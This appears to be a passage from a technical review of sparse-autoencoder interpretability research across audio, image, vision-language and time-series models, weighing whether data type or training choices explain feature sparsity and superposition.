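| Layer | HuBERT, two seeds: speech | HuBERT, two seeds: everyday sounds | HuBERT, two seeds: music | HuBERT and Whisper: speech |
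|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 419 | 447 | 363 | 50 |
| 4 | 1,768 | 1,395 | 1,517 | 95 |
| 7 | 2,930 | 2,292 | 2,537 | 65 |
| 10 | 4,295 | 2,725 | 3,390 | 125 |
| 12 | 3,164 | 1,826 | 2,267 | 180 |

Half of 6,144 is 3,072, so among these layers the claim is true for speech at layers 10 and 12, for music only at layer 10, and for everyday sounds at none. HuBERT and Whisper never share more than 3% of their units. The two models differ in both their objectives and their training recordings, so it isn't clear which difference explains the small overlap, but working with sound was evidently not enough to give them the same features.

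Some of the audio units are still useful. Whisper sometimes detects speech in recordings that contain none. Aparin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict these errors from the unit values, selected the 100 most informative units, and pushed their values away from those associated with errors. Across three data sets, the average rate of false detections fell from 0.37 to 0.11, while the word error rate on real speech rose from 5.1% to 5.5%. A steering vector computed without the autoencoder reduced the rate of false detections only to about 0.22. On one data set, however, inserting the autoencoder without steering had already lowered the rate from 0.51 to 0.36. Tripling the steering strength removed nearly all the false detections but raised the word error rate to 98.4%.

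They also labelled a unit with a phoneme, such as a particular vowel, if that phoneme was present in most of the frames where the unit was active. In 92% of Whisper's frames and 89% of HuBERT's, at least one active unit had the correct label. This is a lenient test, because about 50 units are active in a typical frame and only one has to be right. Individual units also detected laughter, sighs and sneezes, but none reliably detected breathing or animal sounds.

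### Counting active units in images

For images, the most direct evidence is the number of active units (L0). Joseph and colleagues report that good autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, a language model, have 12 to 74 active units per token. For CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, they report about 500 or more per patch at a similar level of explained variance (the share of the variation in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces).

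They suggest four explanations, of which only the first is directly about images. It is that visual information may be denser than text and may lack the pattern of natural language, in which a few words are very common and most are rare.

The second is patch size. This version of CLIP divides an image into about 50 patches, whereas GPT-2 can read 1,024 tokens at once, about 20 times as many. Dividing 500 by 20 gives 25 units, which is well within the range for text. But this adjustment assumes that one picture should contain as much information as a page or two of writing, and it's hard to say why it should.

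Their third explanation is that image models have a class token as well as patch tokens. The class token is an extra vector that gathers information about the whole image, and it may need many more units than a word does, especially in later layers.

The fourth explanation is that researchers borrowed their training methods from work on text, and the evaluation tables in *Prisma* give it considerable support. Of the 12 penalty-trained autoencoders on image patches alone, 11 had a sparsity penalty λ of at most 0.0000003. They used between about 760 and 1,010 units per patch and explained 99% of the variance. But CLIP's layers have only 768 dimensions, and Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction becomes trivial when the number of units used (L0) approaches the number of dimensions, so we can learn little about images from these counts. The twelfth autoencoder had a penalty of 0.0001 and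 used 89 units, but explained only 72% of the variance.

The results for class tokens depend heavily on the training method. At the last layer, an autoencoder trained with a penalty used 386 units and explained 65% of the variance, while one that kept only the 64 largest values explained 84% of the variance in the same vectors. Joseph and colleagues still found polysemantic units in autoencoders limited to 64 or 128 active units. They suggest that images may need more active units, but poor training could also have produced the polysemantic units.

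*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) builds the difference into its experiments. It allows 32 active units for text models, 64 for models of both text and images, and 128 for image models, on the grounds that images contain more information than one-sentence captions. This assumption is sensible, but dictionaries made in this way can't test it. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on three image models with a wide range of settings and found that the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction followed the same trends as in language models. But they used only class tokens, so their result doesn't contradict the high counts for patches.

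### Text and images in the same model

A model that accepts both text and images allows a fairer comparison, because the same weights process both. An image encoder first turns the picture into vectors, which the language model processes alongside text tokens. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, trained autoencoders on four layers of such a model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Each autoencoder processed both image patches and text tokens, with 256 active units for either, so the model, layer and autoencoder settings were the same for both.

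Liao and colleagues then gave each unit a monosemanticity score, which is higher when the inputs that activate the unit resemble one another. Units that responded to both images and text averaged 0.49 to 0.51 on images and 0.86 to 0.87 on text. The researchers take this to suggest that single-concept units are inherently harder to learn for images.

The gap is large, but the two scores may not be on the same scale. A separate model, SigLIP2, measured how similar the inputs were. The texts were one-sentence captions written by another model, so they were probably more uniform than the photographs. The word "dog" is also the same each time it occurs, while pictures of dogs vary, so even a unit that responded only to dogs might score lower on images. To interpret the gap, we would need to know how random sets of image patches and caption words score. The model being studied may also favour text,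 because its developers built it by adding vision to a language model.

Liao and colleagues also tested whether redundancy between patches was part of the problem. They grouped nearby patches that the model's attention linked, then added a penalty that encouraged patches in the same group to share units and different groups to use different ones. The number of active units fell from 256 to between 180 and 215, while explained variance stayed above 99%. For units that responded to both data types, the image score rose by between 0.01 and 0.04, but the text score rose by a similar amount, so the gap hardly changed. For units that responded only to images, the score fell at three of the four layers. Redundancy seems to account for some of the extra active units but little of the difference in monosemanticity.

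*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) also reports better results for text. It compares text-only, image-only and mixed autoencoders for a single model, and the text-only ones had the lowest reconstruction error. However, all three kinds started from a dictionary trained on the original language model, which gave text an advantage.

Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, found much sparser codes. Their autoencoders for LLaVA-Next, a vision-language model, were trained on both image and text tokens and had an average L0 of only 5. When they replaced the activations of all image tokens with the reconstructions, the model did only slightly worse on questions about images, but when they replaced those of the text tokens as well, its accuracy fell almost to chance. They attribute this drop to the difference between the captions used for training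 and the multiple-choice questions used for testing. The image result is less impressive in the later layers, because deleting all image tokens after layer 12 had almost no effect on the coherence of the model's descriptions.

They also made steering vectors that change what the model reports seeing. When they steered a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic. A combination of 20 units achieved most of the effect of such a vector. That is far fewer than the 1,152 units involved in erasing a vowel, but the tests measure different things. Steering requires only enough units to produce a concept, while erasure requires removing every unit from which a classifier could still detect it. Researchers therefore need to use the same test to compare how widely models spread concepts in different types of data.

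Data type can still matter inside a shared model. Rajaram and colleagues found that steering vectors derived from text worked no better on image tokens than random vectors. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, found a similar mismatch in CLIP, which has separate encoders for images and text but trains them to give matching outputs. They trained one autoencoder on each encoder's outputs and looked for pairs of units that were active on the same image–caption pairs. Two units that both responded to baseball had directions about 55 degrees apart. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, warns that conclusions about the geometry of text features do not automatically apply to other data. These findings are a good reason to check each data type separately, but they don't show that image features are harder to understand.

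The training objective can also make a difference when the data type stays the same. Olson and colleagues used autoencoder units to classify the same photographs with CLIP and with DINOv2, which learned from images without captions. DINOv2's accuracy held up across a wide range of sparsity penalties, whereas CLIP's dropped when the penalty was strong. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) connected image encoders to language models and counted the active visual features per image. It found an average of about 5 for CLIP, 8 for I-JEPA (another model that learned without captions) and 9 for DINOv2. These models differ in more than their objectives, but the count nearly doubles from CLIP to DINOv2 even though both process images. CLIP and GPT-2 differ in both objective and data, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference in L0 is due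 to images.

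## The view that training and tools matter more than data

The differences between CLIP and DINOv2, and between HuBERT and Whisper, show that data type isn't the only thing that affects what researchers find in a network. The training-and-tools view is the stronger claim that data type matters less than the choices of developers and researchers. Researchers can test this by changing the objective, architecture or tool while keeping the data type fixed, and measuring how much interpretability changes. They have done this mainly for images, because people can look at the pictures that activate a neuron and judge what they have in common.

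### Different ways of examining the same network

In *Network Dissection* (2017), researchers compared the neurons in a layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with concepts that people had outlined in photographs, and counted the neurons that matched a concept. They then rotated the layer's 256-dimensional representation at random and measured again. This changed only the directions they examined, not the network, but the measured interpretability fell as the rotation grew. An analyst who examines the wrong directions will therefore underestimate how interpretable a network is.

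*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people could predict what excites a neuron. Participants saw the images that excited a neuron in InceptionV1 most and least, then chose which of two new photographs also excited it strongly. They were right 92% of the time when the example images were photographs and 82% when they were synthetic images optimised for the neuron, compared with 50% for guessing. Both conditions used the same network, so the ten-point gap came from the tool used to explain it.

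In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) gave the same kind of test to more than 1,900 people, using randomly chosen neurons from nine image models. The models had several architectures and between 7 million and 89 million parameters. Some were trained on about a million labelled photographs and others on 400 million images with captions. Participants scored about 80% on all of them when the examples were photographs, and no model did better than InceptionV1, which was almost a decade old. This result counts against the view that training and architecture matter much, unless the test was too crude to detect the differences.

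There are reasons to think it was. The 80% applies only to the easiest version, in which the two new photographs come from the extremes of the neuron's range. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme photographs, scores dropped sharply. People can also answer by elimination. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test for two of the nine models, but replaced the most exciting images with images from the middle of the neuron's range, which reveal almost nothing about what it detects. Participants should then have been right half the time. They were right in 60.0% of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. They could still see the least exciting images, and someone who sees corn in several of those can reject a new photograph of corn without knowing what the neuron detects.

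Subtracting the new baselines reverses a published ranking. Zimmermann and colleagues reported scores of 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32, but ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 is 26.4 points above its own. Another reasonable correction is to divide each gain by the points available above the baseline. By that measure, ResNet-50 gained 23 of 40 points, or 57.5%, and ViT-B/32 gained 26.4 of 46.4, or 56.9%, which is practically a tie. The control is good evidence that the original ranking is unreliable, but it doesn't establish the opposite one.

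The test may also have missed differences because it used single neurons. In an earlier study of image models, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) found that superposition affects some models more than others, so examining neurons can hide differences between models.

### Six image models

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* therefore uses sparse autoencoders and two new tests to compare six vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B learned to predict labels (supervised training). The other four, CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3, are foundation models, trained for general use and about the same size as ViT-B. For a late layer of each model, Colin and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 38 active units per patch and ten times as many units as the layer had dimensions, so L0, which had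 differed so much between earlier studies, was the same for all six.

For each autoencoder unit, participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heatmaps showing where it was active in each photograph. In one test, they clicked where they expected the unit to be active in a new photograph. In the other, they described what the unit represented in a short sentence and rated their confidence. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people who passed the quality checks.

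The researchers scored a click by its percentile p, the share of the heatmap with a lower value than the place clicked. If m is the percentile of the heatmap's mean value, the score is

0.5 × p/m when p is below m, and 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m) otherwise.

Suppose the mean activation is at the 70th percentile. A click at the 94th percentile scores 0.9, and one at the 35th scores 0.25. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but it is the score for clicking on a spot of average activation. A random click would score only 0.40 on average in this example, because most of the image lies below the mean. Random clicking tends to score lower the more a unit's activity is concentrated in a small area, so treating 0.5 as chance can't explain why models with such units did well.

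A description's plausibility is its similarity, computed by CLIP, to the relevant parts of the nine photographs. Mismatched pairs average 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same unit. The table gives the median scores and the share of variance each autoencoder explained.

| Model | Learned from | Clicks (0–100) | Clicks, other heatmap method | Plausibility | Agreement | Variance explained |
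|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | labels | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 71% |
| ViT-B | labels | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 72% |
| CLIP | images and text | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 73% |
| SigLIP | images and text | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 90% |
| DINOv2 | images | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 80% |
| DINOv3 | images | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 82% |

ViT-B did better than all four foundation models on every measure. The plausibility scores came from CLIP, which was also one of the models tested, but six other scoring models also put the two supervised models on top and SigLIP last. People were most confident about DINOv2, although their clicks were least accurate and their descriptions agreed least for that model. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) also found supervised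 models ahead, though this was the same group using a similar test.

Two properties of the models predicted the scores, locality and coarse agreement with human categories. Locality runs from 0 for a heatmap that is equally active everywhere to 1 for a single active pixel. Across the six models, it correlated at 0.91 with the click scores and 0.99 with plausibility. Coarse agreement concerns broad distinctions, such as whether a model represents a buffalo as more like a spider than like grass. It correlated at about 0.85 with all three measures on one data set, but less strongly and not significantly on another. Agreement on fine distinctions, such as those between butterfly species, did not predict the scores.

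Colin and colleagues point out that DINOv3's training objective encourages local features, which might explain why its click score is almost nine points higher than DINOv2's. If so, developers could make image models more interpretable by changing the objective. But with only six models, the effect of locality is hard to separate from the effects of other properties that vary with it. Zimmermann and colleagues had already found no reliable link between localised activity and interpretability in individual neurons.

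### What caused the gap

All six models process images, so the type of data can't explain the 15-point gap between ViT-B and DINOv2. This is the study's strongest evidence for the training-and-tools view. The training objective may not have caused the gap, though, because the models also learned from different collections of images. Size alone had about as much effect as some differences in training. ViT-S and ViT-B both learned from labels, but their click scores differ by 5.7 points, compared with 6.4 points between ViT-B and DINOv3.

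The choice of features may also have favoured the supervised models. For each of 559 photographs from ImageNet, a collection of labelled images, the researchers selected the three units in each model that mattered most to a classifier trained on that model's representation. This made the features comparable in function, but the supervised models had already learned to sort photographs into named categories. DINOv2 may have more interpretable features that matter for other tasks, such as judging depth. The procedure also selected 1,305 different units for ViT-B but only 545 for CLIP, so it didn't sample the models evenly.

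The click scores depend partly on how the heatmaps are made. Rescoring the same clicks with a different heatmap method cut ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 from 6.4 points to 1.4 and put ViT-S below both CLIP and DINOv3. ViT-B still ranked first, but under this method the evidence that supervised models are more interpretable comes largely from the descriptions.

Differences in reconstruction quality may also explain the results. The models' ranking by plausibility is almost the reverse of their ranking by variance explained (the last column of the table), with only DINOv2 and DINOv3 out of place. Colin and colleagues argue that reconstruction quality can't account for the results, since the better-reconstructed models were harder to interpret. But an autoencoder that leaves out 28% of the variance, as ViT-B's does, may omit what people would find hardest to interpret. SigLIP's autoencoder leaves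 out only 10%, so participants may have seen more of its difficult features. Comparing the models at equal reconstruction quality as well as equal L0 would help to settle this.

The study also concludes that interpretability is unrelated to performance. It found no significant correlation between interpretability and performance at image classification, segmentation (dividing an image into labelled regions) or grouping patches into objects. But it compared only six models, so even a correlation of −0.77 between plausibility and segmentation wasn't significant, and a trade-off remains possible. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) used an automated test and did find that better classifiers had less interpretable neurons.

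Other comparisons of image models also suggest that training matters, though not always in the same direction. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) examined whether two models that represent one set of images similarly also do so for other sets. The training objective was a central factor, while architecture and size seemed less important. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) measured how closely models match people in grouping the elements of a picture. A supervised ViT-B scored 0.22, compared with 0.44 for DINOv2, 0.45 for a version of CLIP, and 0.49 for agreement between people. The kind of model whose features people understood best was among the least human-like at grouping, so a model can evidently group things as people do without having features that people can easily name.

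The experiments on images don't show that training matters more than data, because nobody has run the same tests on people with sounds or text. A gap of 15 points between two image models is large, but we don't know whether the gap between an image model and a speech model would be 5 points or 50.

### How an architecture can hide pitch

Architecture seems to matter more in some models of sound. A sung vowel or a violin note contains several frequencies at once, and their pattern determines its pitch and timbre (the quality that distinguishes a violin from a flute). *Structural Bottlenecks on Frequency Representation in End-to-End Audio Models* (Cosme-Clifford, 2026) argues that a common architecture makes these frequencies hard to find in the representation, whatever weights the model learns.

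The architecture uses strided convolutions, in which short filters slide along the waveform and the network keeps only every second, fourth, fifth or eighth value, depending on the stage. This is how EnCodec reduces 48,000 samples per second to 150 vectors per second. Reducing the rate can cause aliasing, where frequencies that differ by a multiple of 150 Hz look the same in a signal with only 150 values per second, just as a wheel in a film seems to stand still if it turns exactly once per frame.

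A note whose lowest frequency is 75 Hz has its first six components, or harmonics, at 75, 150, 225, 300, 375 and 450 Hz. At a reduced sampling rate of 150 Hz, they appear at 75, 0, 75, 0, 75 and 0 Hz, leaving only two distinct traces. If n components leave q traces, Cosme-Clifford defines the collapse rate as (n − q)/n, which is 67% here. A note at 80 Hz has no collapse, because its first six harmonics appear at 80, 10, 90, 20, 100 and 30 Hz. In general, if the ratio of the note's lowest frequency to the reduced sampling rate is a fraction with denominator r in lowest terms, the harmonics leave at most r traces. This ratio is 1/2 for the 75 Hz note and 8/15 for the 80 Hz note.

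Cosme-Clifford tested this prediction on EnCodec and two other audio models, DAC and Stable Audio, with 643 synthetic signals. The average collapse rates were 31% to 35%, and the correlation between predicted and observed rates was about 0.99. But the signals were chosen to include every combination from a list of simple fractions, for which collapse is worst, so these averages don't measure how often it happens in ordinary music or speech.

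Two components that the theorem classes as indistinguishable may also still be distinguishable in DAC's representation. The theorem's criterion is that they appear at the same frequency, but the representation has 1,024 channels at each moment, and the two components could activate different ones. The experiment confirms that the traces coincide in frequency, but doesn't establish that the information distinguishing them is gone.

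The second bottleneck is resolution. A filter that covers T seconds of sound can't distinguish frequencies much closer than 1/T Hz. Cosme-Clifford found that even the narrowest filters in the three models were 10 to 35 times wider than this limit. EnCodec's narrowest filter was 14.2 Hz wide, so it couldn't isolate the harmonics of the 80 Hz note, whose traces are only 10 Hz apart. A calculation that used the filters' lengths and strides but not their learned weights predicted the narrowest widths to within 2 Hz, though for Stable Audio it predicted 2.1 Hz when the true value was 1.5 Hz.

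This second problem is partly reversible. Without changing the encoder's weights, Cosme-Clifford passed the representation through a fixed set of filters, each tuned to a narrow band of frequencies, and fitted a linear map that recovered the original representation almost exactly. In DAC, the new representation correctly showed one note replacing another in all 200 chords tested, compared with 60 for the original. The comparison somewhat favors the new representation, because the original was limited to the five channels most responsive to each note, and the chords excluded cases in which traces would collide. The filters also came within about twice the theoretical limit, but the added filters changed that limit. Stable Audio's narrowest filter became wider, from 1.5 to 2.1 Hz.

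Even with these reservations, the result resembles the rotation of AlexNet in reverse, because pitch became easier to read along suitable directions while the weights stayed the same. The result may also help explain why Aparin and colleagues could not find a sparse code for EnCodec. However, they did find units for particular phonemes in HuBERT, which also begins with strided convolutions, so this architecture does not make every property of sound hard to find.

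### When the data shape the training

A supporter of the data-specific view can accept all this and reply that developers choose objectives and architectures to suit the data. A second of sound contains tens of thousands of samples, so audio models need to shorten the sequence, whereas a sentence is only a few dozen tokens long. Aliasing also damages some signals much more than others. Cosme-Clifford found almost no collapse for strongly inharmonic sounds, whose frequencies are not whole multiples of the lowest one. The architecture causes the difficulty only with certain kinds of signal, and those signals are part of what makes sound different from text.

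But developers who work with sound don't have to accept the problem. Cosme-Clifford notes that some audio models begin with a stage designed to separate frequencies, and that such stages address both bottlenecks, although the study did not test any. The choice of sampling rate also matters, because 44.1 kHz produces far fewer collisions than 48 kHz for typical notes. If developers can remove much of the difficulty while still working with sound, it is misleading to attribute the difficulty to sound itself.

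Developers trained the six vision transformers in several ways on the same type of data, so the type of data cannot directly explain why participants understood some models' features better than others. But it does affect which training objectives are available. People can label millions of photographs because they recognise what is in them, and training on such labels produced the features that participants understood best. Few people could label a protein sequence or a vibration recording by looking at it, so developers who work with such data often have to use objectives that need no labels.

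## Whether superposition appears with every type of data

Superposition should appear in networks trained on any type of data if it comes from representation learning itself, but only with some types if it depends on the data. Researchers have a good account of when superposition should occur, but they developed it using tiny networks whose features they chose themselves. There is little evidence from real models trained on data other than text, and much of it shows only that a sparse autoencoder can find features in them.

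### A toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied a network whose input is a list x of n numbers, each of which stands for one feature. A feature is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, h = Wx, where m is smaller than n, and then rebuilds it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

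Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and b shifts the outputs. Training minimises the squared differences between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance.

With five features and two hidden dimensions, the number of features a trained network stores depends on how often they are active. If they are always active, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and ignores the rest. If each is zero 80% of the time, it stores four, in two pairs that point in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. The squared overlaps in a pentagon add up to 7.5, the smallest total possible for five directions in two dimensions.

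Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, use a formula from the same work for the share of a dimension that each feature has to itself:

D_i = ‖W_i‖⁴ / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

This is 1 for a feature at right angles to all the others, 1/2 for each member of an opposite pair, and 2/5 for each corner of a pentagon.

The case of two equally important features and one hidden dimension is simple enough to work out by hand. Let each feature be active with probability p, independently of the other, and uniform between 0 and 1 when active. One option is to store them in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂ and the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If x₁ is 0.7 and x₂ is 0, the outputs are 0.7 and 0, both correct. If x₁ is 0.7 and x₂ is 0.2, then h is 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.2. Errors occur only when both features are active, and each error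 equals the smaller of the two values. The mean square of the smaller of two independent uniform random numbers is 1/6. Both features are active with probability p², so the average squared error, summed over the two outputs, is p²/3.

The other option is to store x₁ exactly and always guess the mean, p/2, for x₂. The cost is then the variance of x₂, which is p/3 − p²/4. Opposite directions cost less when

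p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, or p < 4/7.

When each feature is active with probability p = 0.1, superposition gives a loss of 0.003 and storing only one feature gives a loss of 0.031. At p = 0.9, the losses are 0.27 and 0.10. The order reverses because the loss from ignoring a feature is roughly proportional to p when p is small, while the loss from sharing a dimension is proportional to p², the probability that both features are active at once.

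This calculation compares only two candidate solutions. Adding a small positive constant to both outputs slightly improves the solution that uses opposite directions, because its outputs are too small whenever both features are active. The true threshold is therefore somewhat above 4/7. Elhage and colleagues compared three candidates, including one that stores only x₂, over a range of sparsity and importance. The best candidate switched abruptly from one arrangement to another, as did the networks they trained.

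The ReLU is essential because without it, each active feature would produce a false negative value for the other one. Opposite directions would then give a loss of 2p/3, which is worse than storing one feature at every p. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, proved how much a nonlinear output can reduce the loss in a close variant of the model, which cubes its outputs instead of applying a ReLU. With d hidden dimensions, more than d³ features, and p below about 1/d³, the best weights reduce the loss by an amount proportional to pd³, compared with pd when features don't overlap. For ten dimensions, the reduction is therefore about a hundred times larger with overlap, apart from constants that the proof leaves open. Training may not find these weights.

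### What triggers it

Superposition occurs only if the data contain more useful features than the layer has dimensions and these features are seldom active together. These conditions are not specific to text, images or sound. They depend on the model's width as well as the data, so the same data could produce superposition in a narrow network but not in a wide one.

The training objective also matters, because it determines how important each feature is. Suppose errors in x₂ count I times as much as errors in x₁, where I ≤ 1. Using opposite directions then gives a loss of (1 + I)p²/6, while ignoring x₂ gives a loss of I(p/3 − p²/4), so superposition has the lower loss when p is below 4I/(2 + 5I). Storing a feature one tenth as important as its partner therefore reduces the loss only if p is below 0.16, compared with 0.57 for an equally important one.

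Elhage and colleagues argue that features are sparse in both images and text, since most positions in an image don't contain a horizontal edge and most tokens don't refer to Martin Luther King. If sound has many more properties present at once, as the data-specific view suggests, their toy model predicts that networks trained on sound should show less superposition, because they would leave features out rather than pack more of them together. However, the toy features occur independently of one another, unlike most properties of real data, and they say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

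### Polysemantic neurons with room to spare

A neuron can respond to several features even when the network has enough neurons to represent each feature separately. Shi and colleagues describe research by Lecomte and colleagues on this effect, called "incidental polysemanticity". Random initial weights can place several features close to the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that favours sparse activations can then keep them there. Lecomte and colleagues established this in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models.

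Spare neurons don't prevent such accidents. If 100 features were each assigned to one of 1,000 neurons at random, each of the 4,950 pairs of features would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so about five pairs would share one. This could happen with any type of data, but a different starting point or training procedure might avoid it.

Some polysemanticity may also come from how researchers define concepts. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compared the most active 30% of GPT-2's neurons for different classes of text. Favourable and unfavourable film reviews shared more than 60% of these neurons, whereas random sets would share about 30%. This large overlap is unsurprising because the two classes also share most of their vocabulary. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies a related problem that is specific to text. A neuron that responds to both river banks and savings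 banks may seem to represent two concepts when it only detects the word "bank". Measures that ignore this can overestimate superposition in language models.

According to Shi and colleagues, demonstrating superposition requires showing that a layer has more recoverable features than dimensions. A sparse autoencoder with more units than dimensions doesn't prove this, because its units may be fragments or mixtures of the network's features. This applies to every type of data, including text.

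### A forecasting model that may not need it

In *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, Yıldırım (2026) looked for superposition in PatchTST, a transformer that forecasts measurements from short, overlapping stretches of their past. The study used eight standard benchmarks covering weather, electricity use, road traffic, exchange rates and electrical transformers, the last in four versions known as ETT. Each model had one layer and a representation with 16 to 128 dimensions. Yıldırım trained sparse autoencoders on a set of neurons inside this layer, with two neurons for each dimension of the representation. The autoencoders' dictionaries had half as many units as there were neurons, the same number, or four times as many.

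If these neurons stored many more features than there are neurons, a larger dictionary should separate more of those features, and replacing the original activations with its reconstructions should harm the forecasts less. But the average difference in forecast error between the smallest and largest dictionaries was only 0.214%. Yıldırım also multiplied the ten most active units by five, which shifted the forecasts by an average of 0.031, where each series has a standard deviation of about one. Yıldırım concludes that PatchTST can forecast these benchmarks well without superposition, which would help explain why simple linear models also do well on them.

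Whether this result is informative depends on how much the neurons contribute. The table gives the change in error for forecasts 96 steps ahead when Yıldırım set all the neurons to zero and, separately, replaced their activations with reconstructions. The last column gives the share of units in the largest dictionary that were never active.

| Benchmark | Neurons | Set to zero | Dictionary of half the width | Dictionary of four times the width | Inactive units |
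|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 128 | +55.2% | +0.42% | +0.23% | 0.2% |
| Electricity | 256 | +131.4% | +3.28% | +2.89% | 4.1% |
| Traffic | 192 | +40.3% | +0.49% | +0.31% | 0.3% |
| Exchange | 32 | +14.1% | +0.98% | +0.93% | 7.0% |
| ETTh1 | 32 | +7.0% | +0.01% | 0.00% | 4.7% |
| ETTh2 | 32 | +7.2% | −0.48% | −0.45% | 3.9% |
| ETTm1 | 32 | +1.2% | +0.37% | +0.28% | 1.6% |
| ETTm2 | 32 | +3.5% | +0.01% | −0.06% | 0.8% |

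Setting the neurons to zero raised the error in 29 of the 32 combinations of benchmark and forecast length and lowered it in the other three. On the ETT data, the neurons affect the error so little that almost any dictionary would pass the test. Electricity is a much better test because removing the neurons more than doubles the error. A dictionary of 128 units, with only 2.5 active at a time, limited the increase to 3.3%, and one eight times as large reduced it only to 2.9%. If the 256 neurons stored thousands of features that mattered for the forecast, 128 units could hardly have done so well.

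Setting the neurons to zero may be the wrong baseline, however. For Traffic forecasts 336 steps ahead, the smallest dictionary had an average of 0.3 active units, so at least 70% of the patches had no active units, and the dictionary returned the same vector for all of them. The error rose by only 3.0% with this dictionary, compared with 12.3% when Yıldırım set the neurons to zero. Much of the neurons' contribution to these forecasts may be close to constant, and replacing their activations with the average would have shown how much.

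Other parts of the evidence are weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract says large portions of the bigger dictionaries are inactive, but the share of inactive units was at most 7% except on Traffic, where it was between 55% and 66% for the three longer forecasts. Yıldırım argues that units can be active without affecting the forecasts, but that argument depends on the replacement and amplification tests, not on the number of inactive units. The shift from amplifying units is also not always small. On Electricity it reached 0.061, nearly a quarter of the model's average error at that forecast length.

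The dictionaries may also have been too sparse to find some features. The largest had only about 1 to 10 units active at a time. Yıldırım raised this to as many as 176 with weaker penalties, but reports only the number of active units, not the effect on forecasts.

The study also examined only one place in the network, with one training run per configuration. Yıldırım acknowledges that the pressure towards superposition should be weakest there, because the layer is at its widest, and treats the absence of superposition there as evidence about the whole network. But because of that width, we can't infer much about the narrower representation that carries information to the output. The single-layer models matched the published PatchTST results on Weather and Electricity, but their error was up to 16% higher on ETTh2, so a better model might use features that these models lack.

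Subject to these limits, the results fit the toy model, in which a network gains nothing by overlapping features when a task needs fewer of them than the layer has dimensions. The results are also evidence against the strongest form of the general view, that every trained network has superposition, but they concern particular benchmarks rather than time series in general. Yıldırım suggests that recordings of brain activity or financial prices may be complex enough to produce superposition.

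### Features in larger forecasting models

In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to a much larger forecasting model, Chronos-T5-Large, which has 710 million parameters. The model converts each value in a series into one of 4,096 tokens and processes the tokens much as a language model processes words. Mishra trained an autoencoder at each of six points in the model, with 8,192 units for 1,024 dimensions and 64 units active at a time. Mishra then removed a single unit in each of 392 experiments on three layers of the encoder, the part of the model that processes the past values. The forecast error rose in every experiment, by as much as 38.6 in a middle layer where the median increase was 1.3.

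Imperfect reconstruction of the activations may explain why every unit tested appeared to matter. In the last encoder layer, removing any one of 200 units raised the error by almost the same amount, about 2.4, but removing them cumulatively barely changed the error, which was 3.59 after the first removal and 3.58 after all 200. The single-unit tests compared forecasts from reconstructed activations, minus one unit, with forecasts from the original activations, so imperfect reconstruction may have added about 2.4 to the error whichever unit Mishra removed. Inserting the complete reconstruction without removing any units would test this explanation. Imperfect reconstruction would not easily explain the very large effects of a few units in the middle layer, which probably do matter.

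Even if all the units matter, the experiments don't test for superposition. About 390 units were in use at the early layer, fewer than its 1,024 dimensions, and about 4,400 at the last encoder layer. The higher number could mean the model stores thousands of overlapping features, or that the autoencoder split a smaller number of features into many units. Mishra could match only 17.2% of all units to simple patterns such as trends, seasonal cycles and sudden shifts in level, so most units have no known meaning that could help decide between these explanations.

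Other studies of large forecasting models leave the same question open. *Finding the Zeitgeist in Time Series Foundation Models* (Divo, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) reports sparse features in Chronos-2 that correspond to coherent patterns over time. *TimeSAE* describes a very sparse dictionary for MOMENT-1-large that explains 79% of the variance and whose individual units change the output predictably when steered. These results suggest that sparse autoencoders are useful for time series, although such autoencoders can find seemingly meaningful units even in untrained networks. The results don't contradict Yıldırım, because a network could store each of these features in its own direction.

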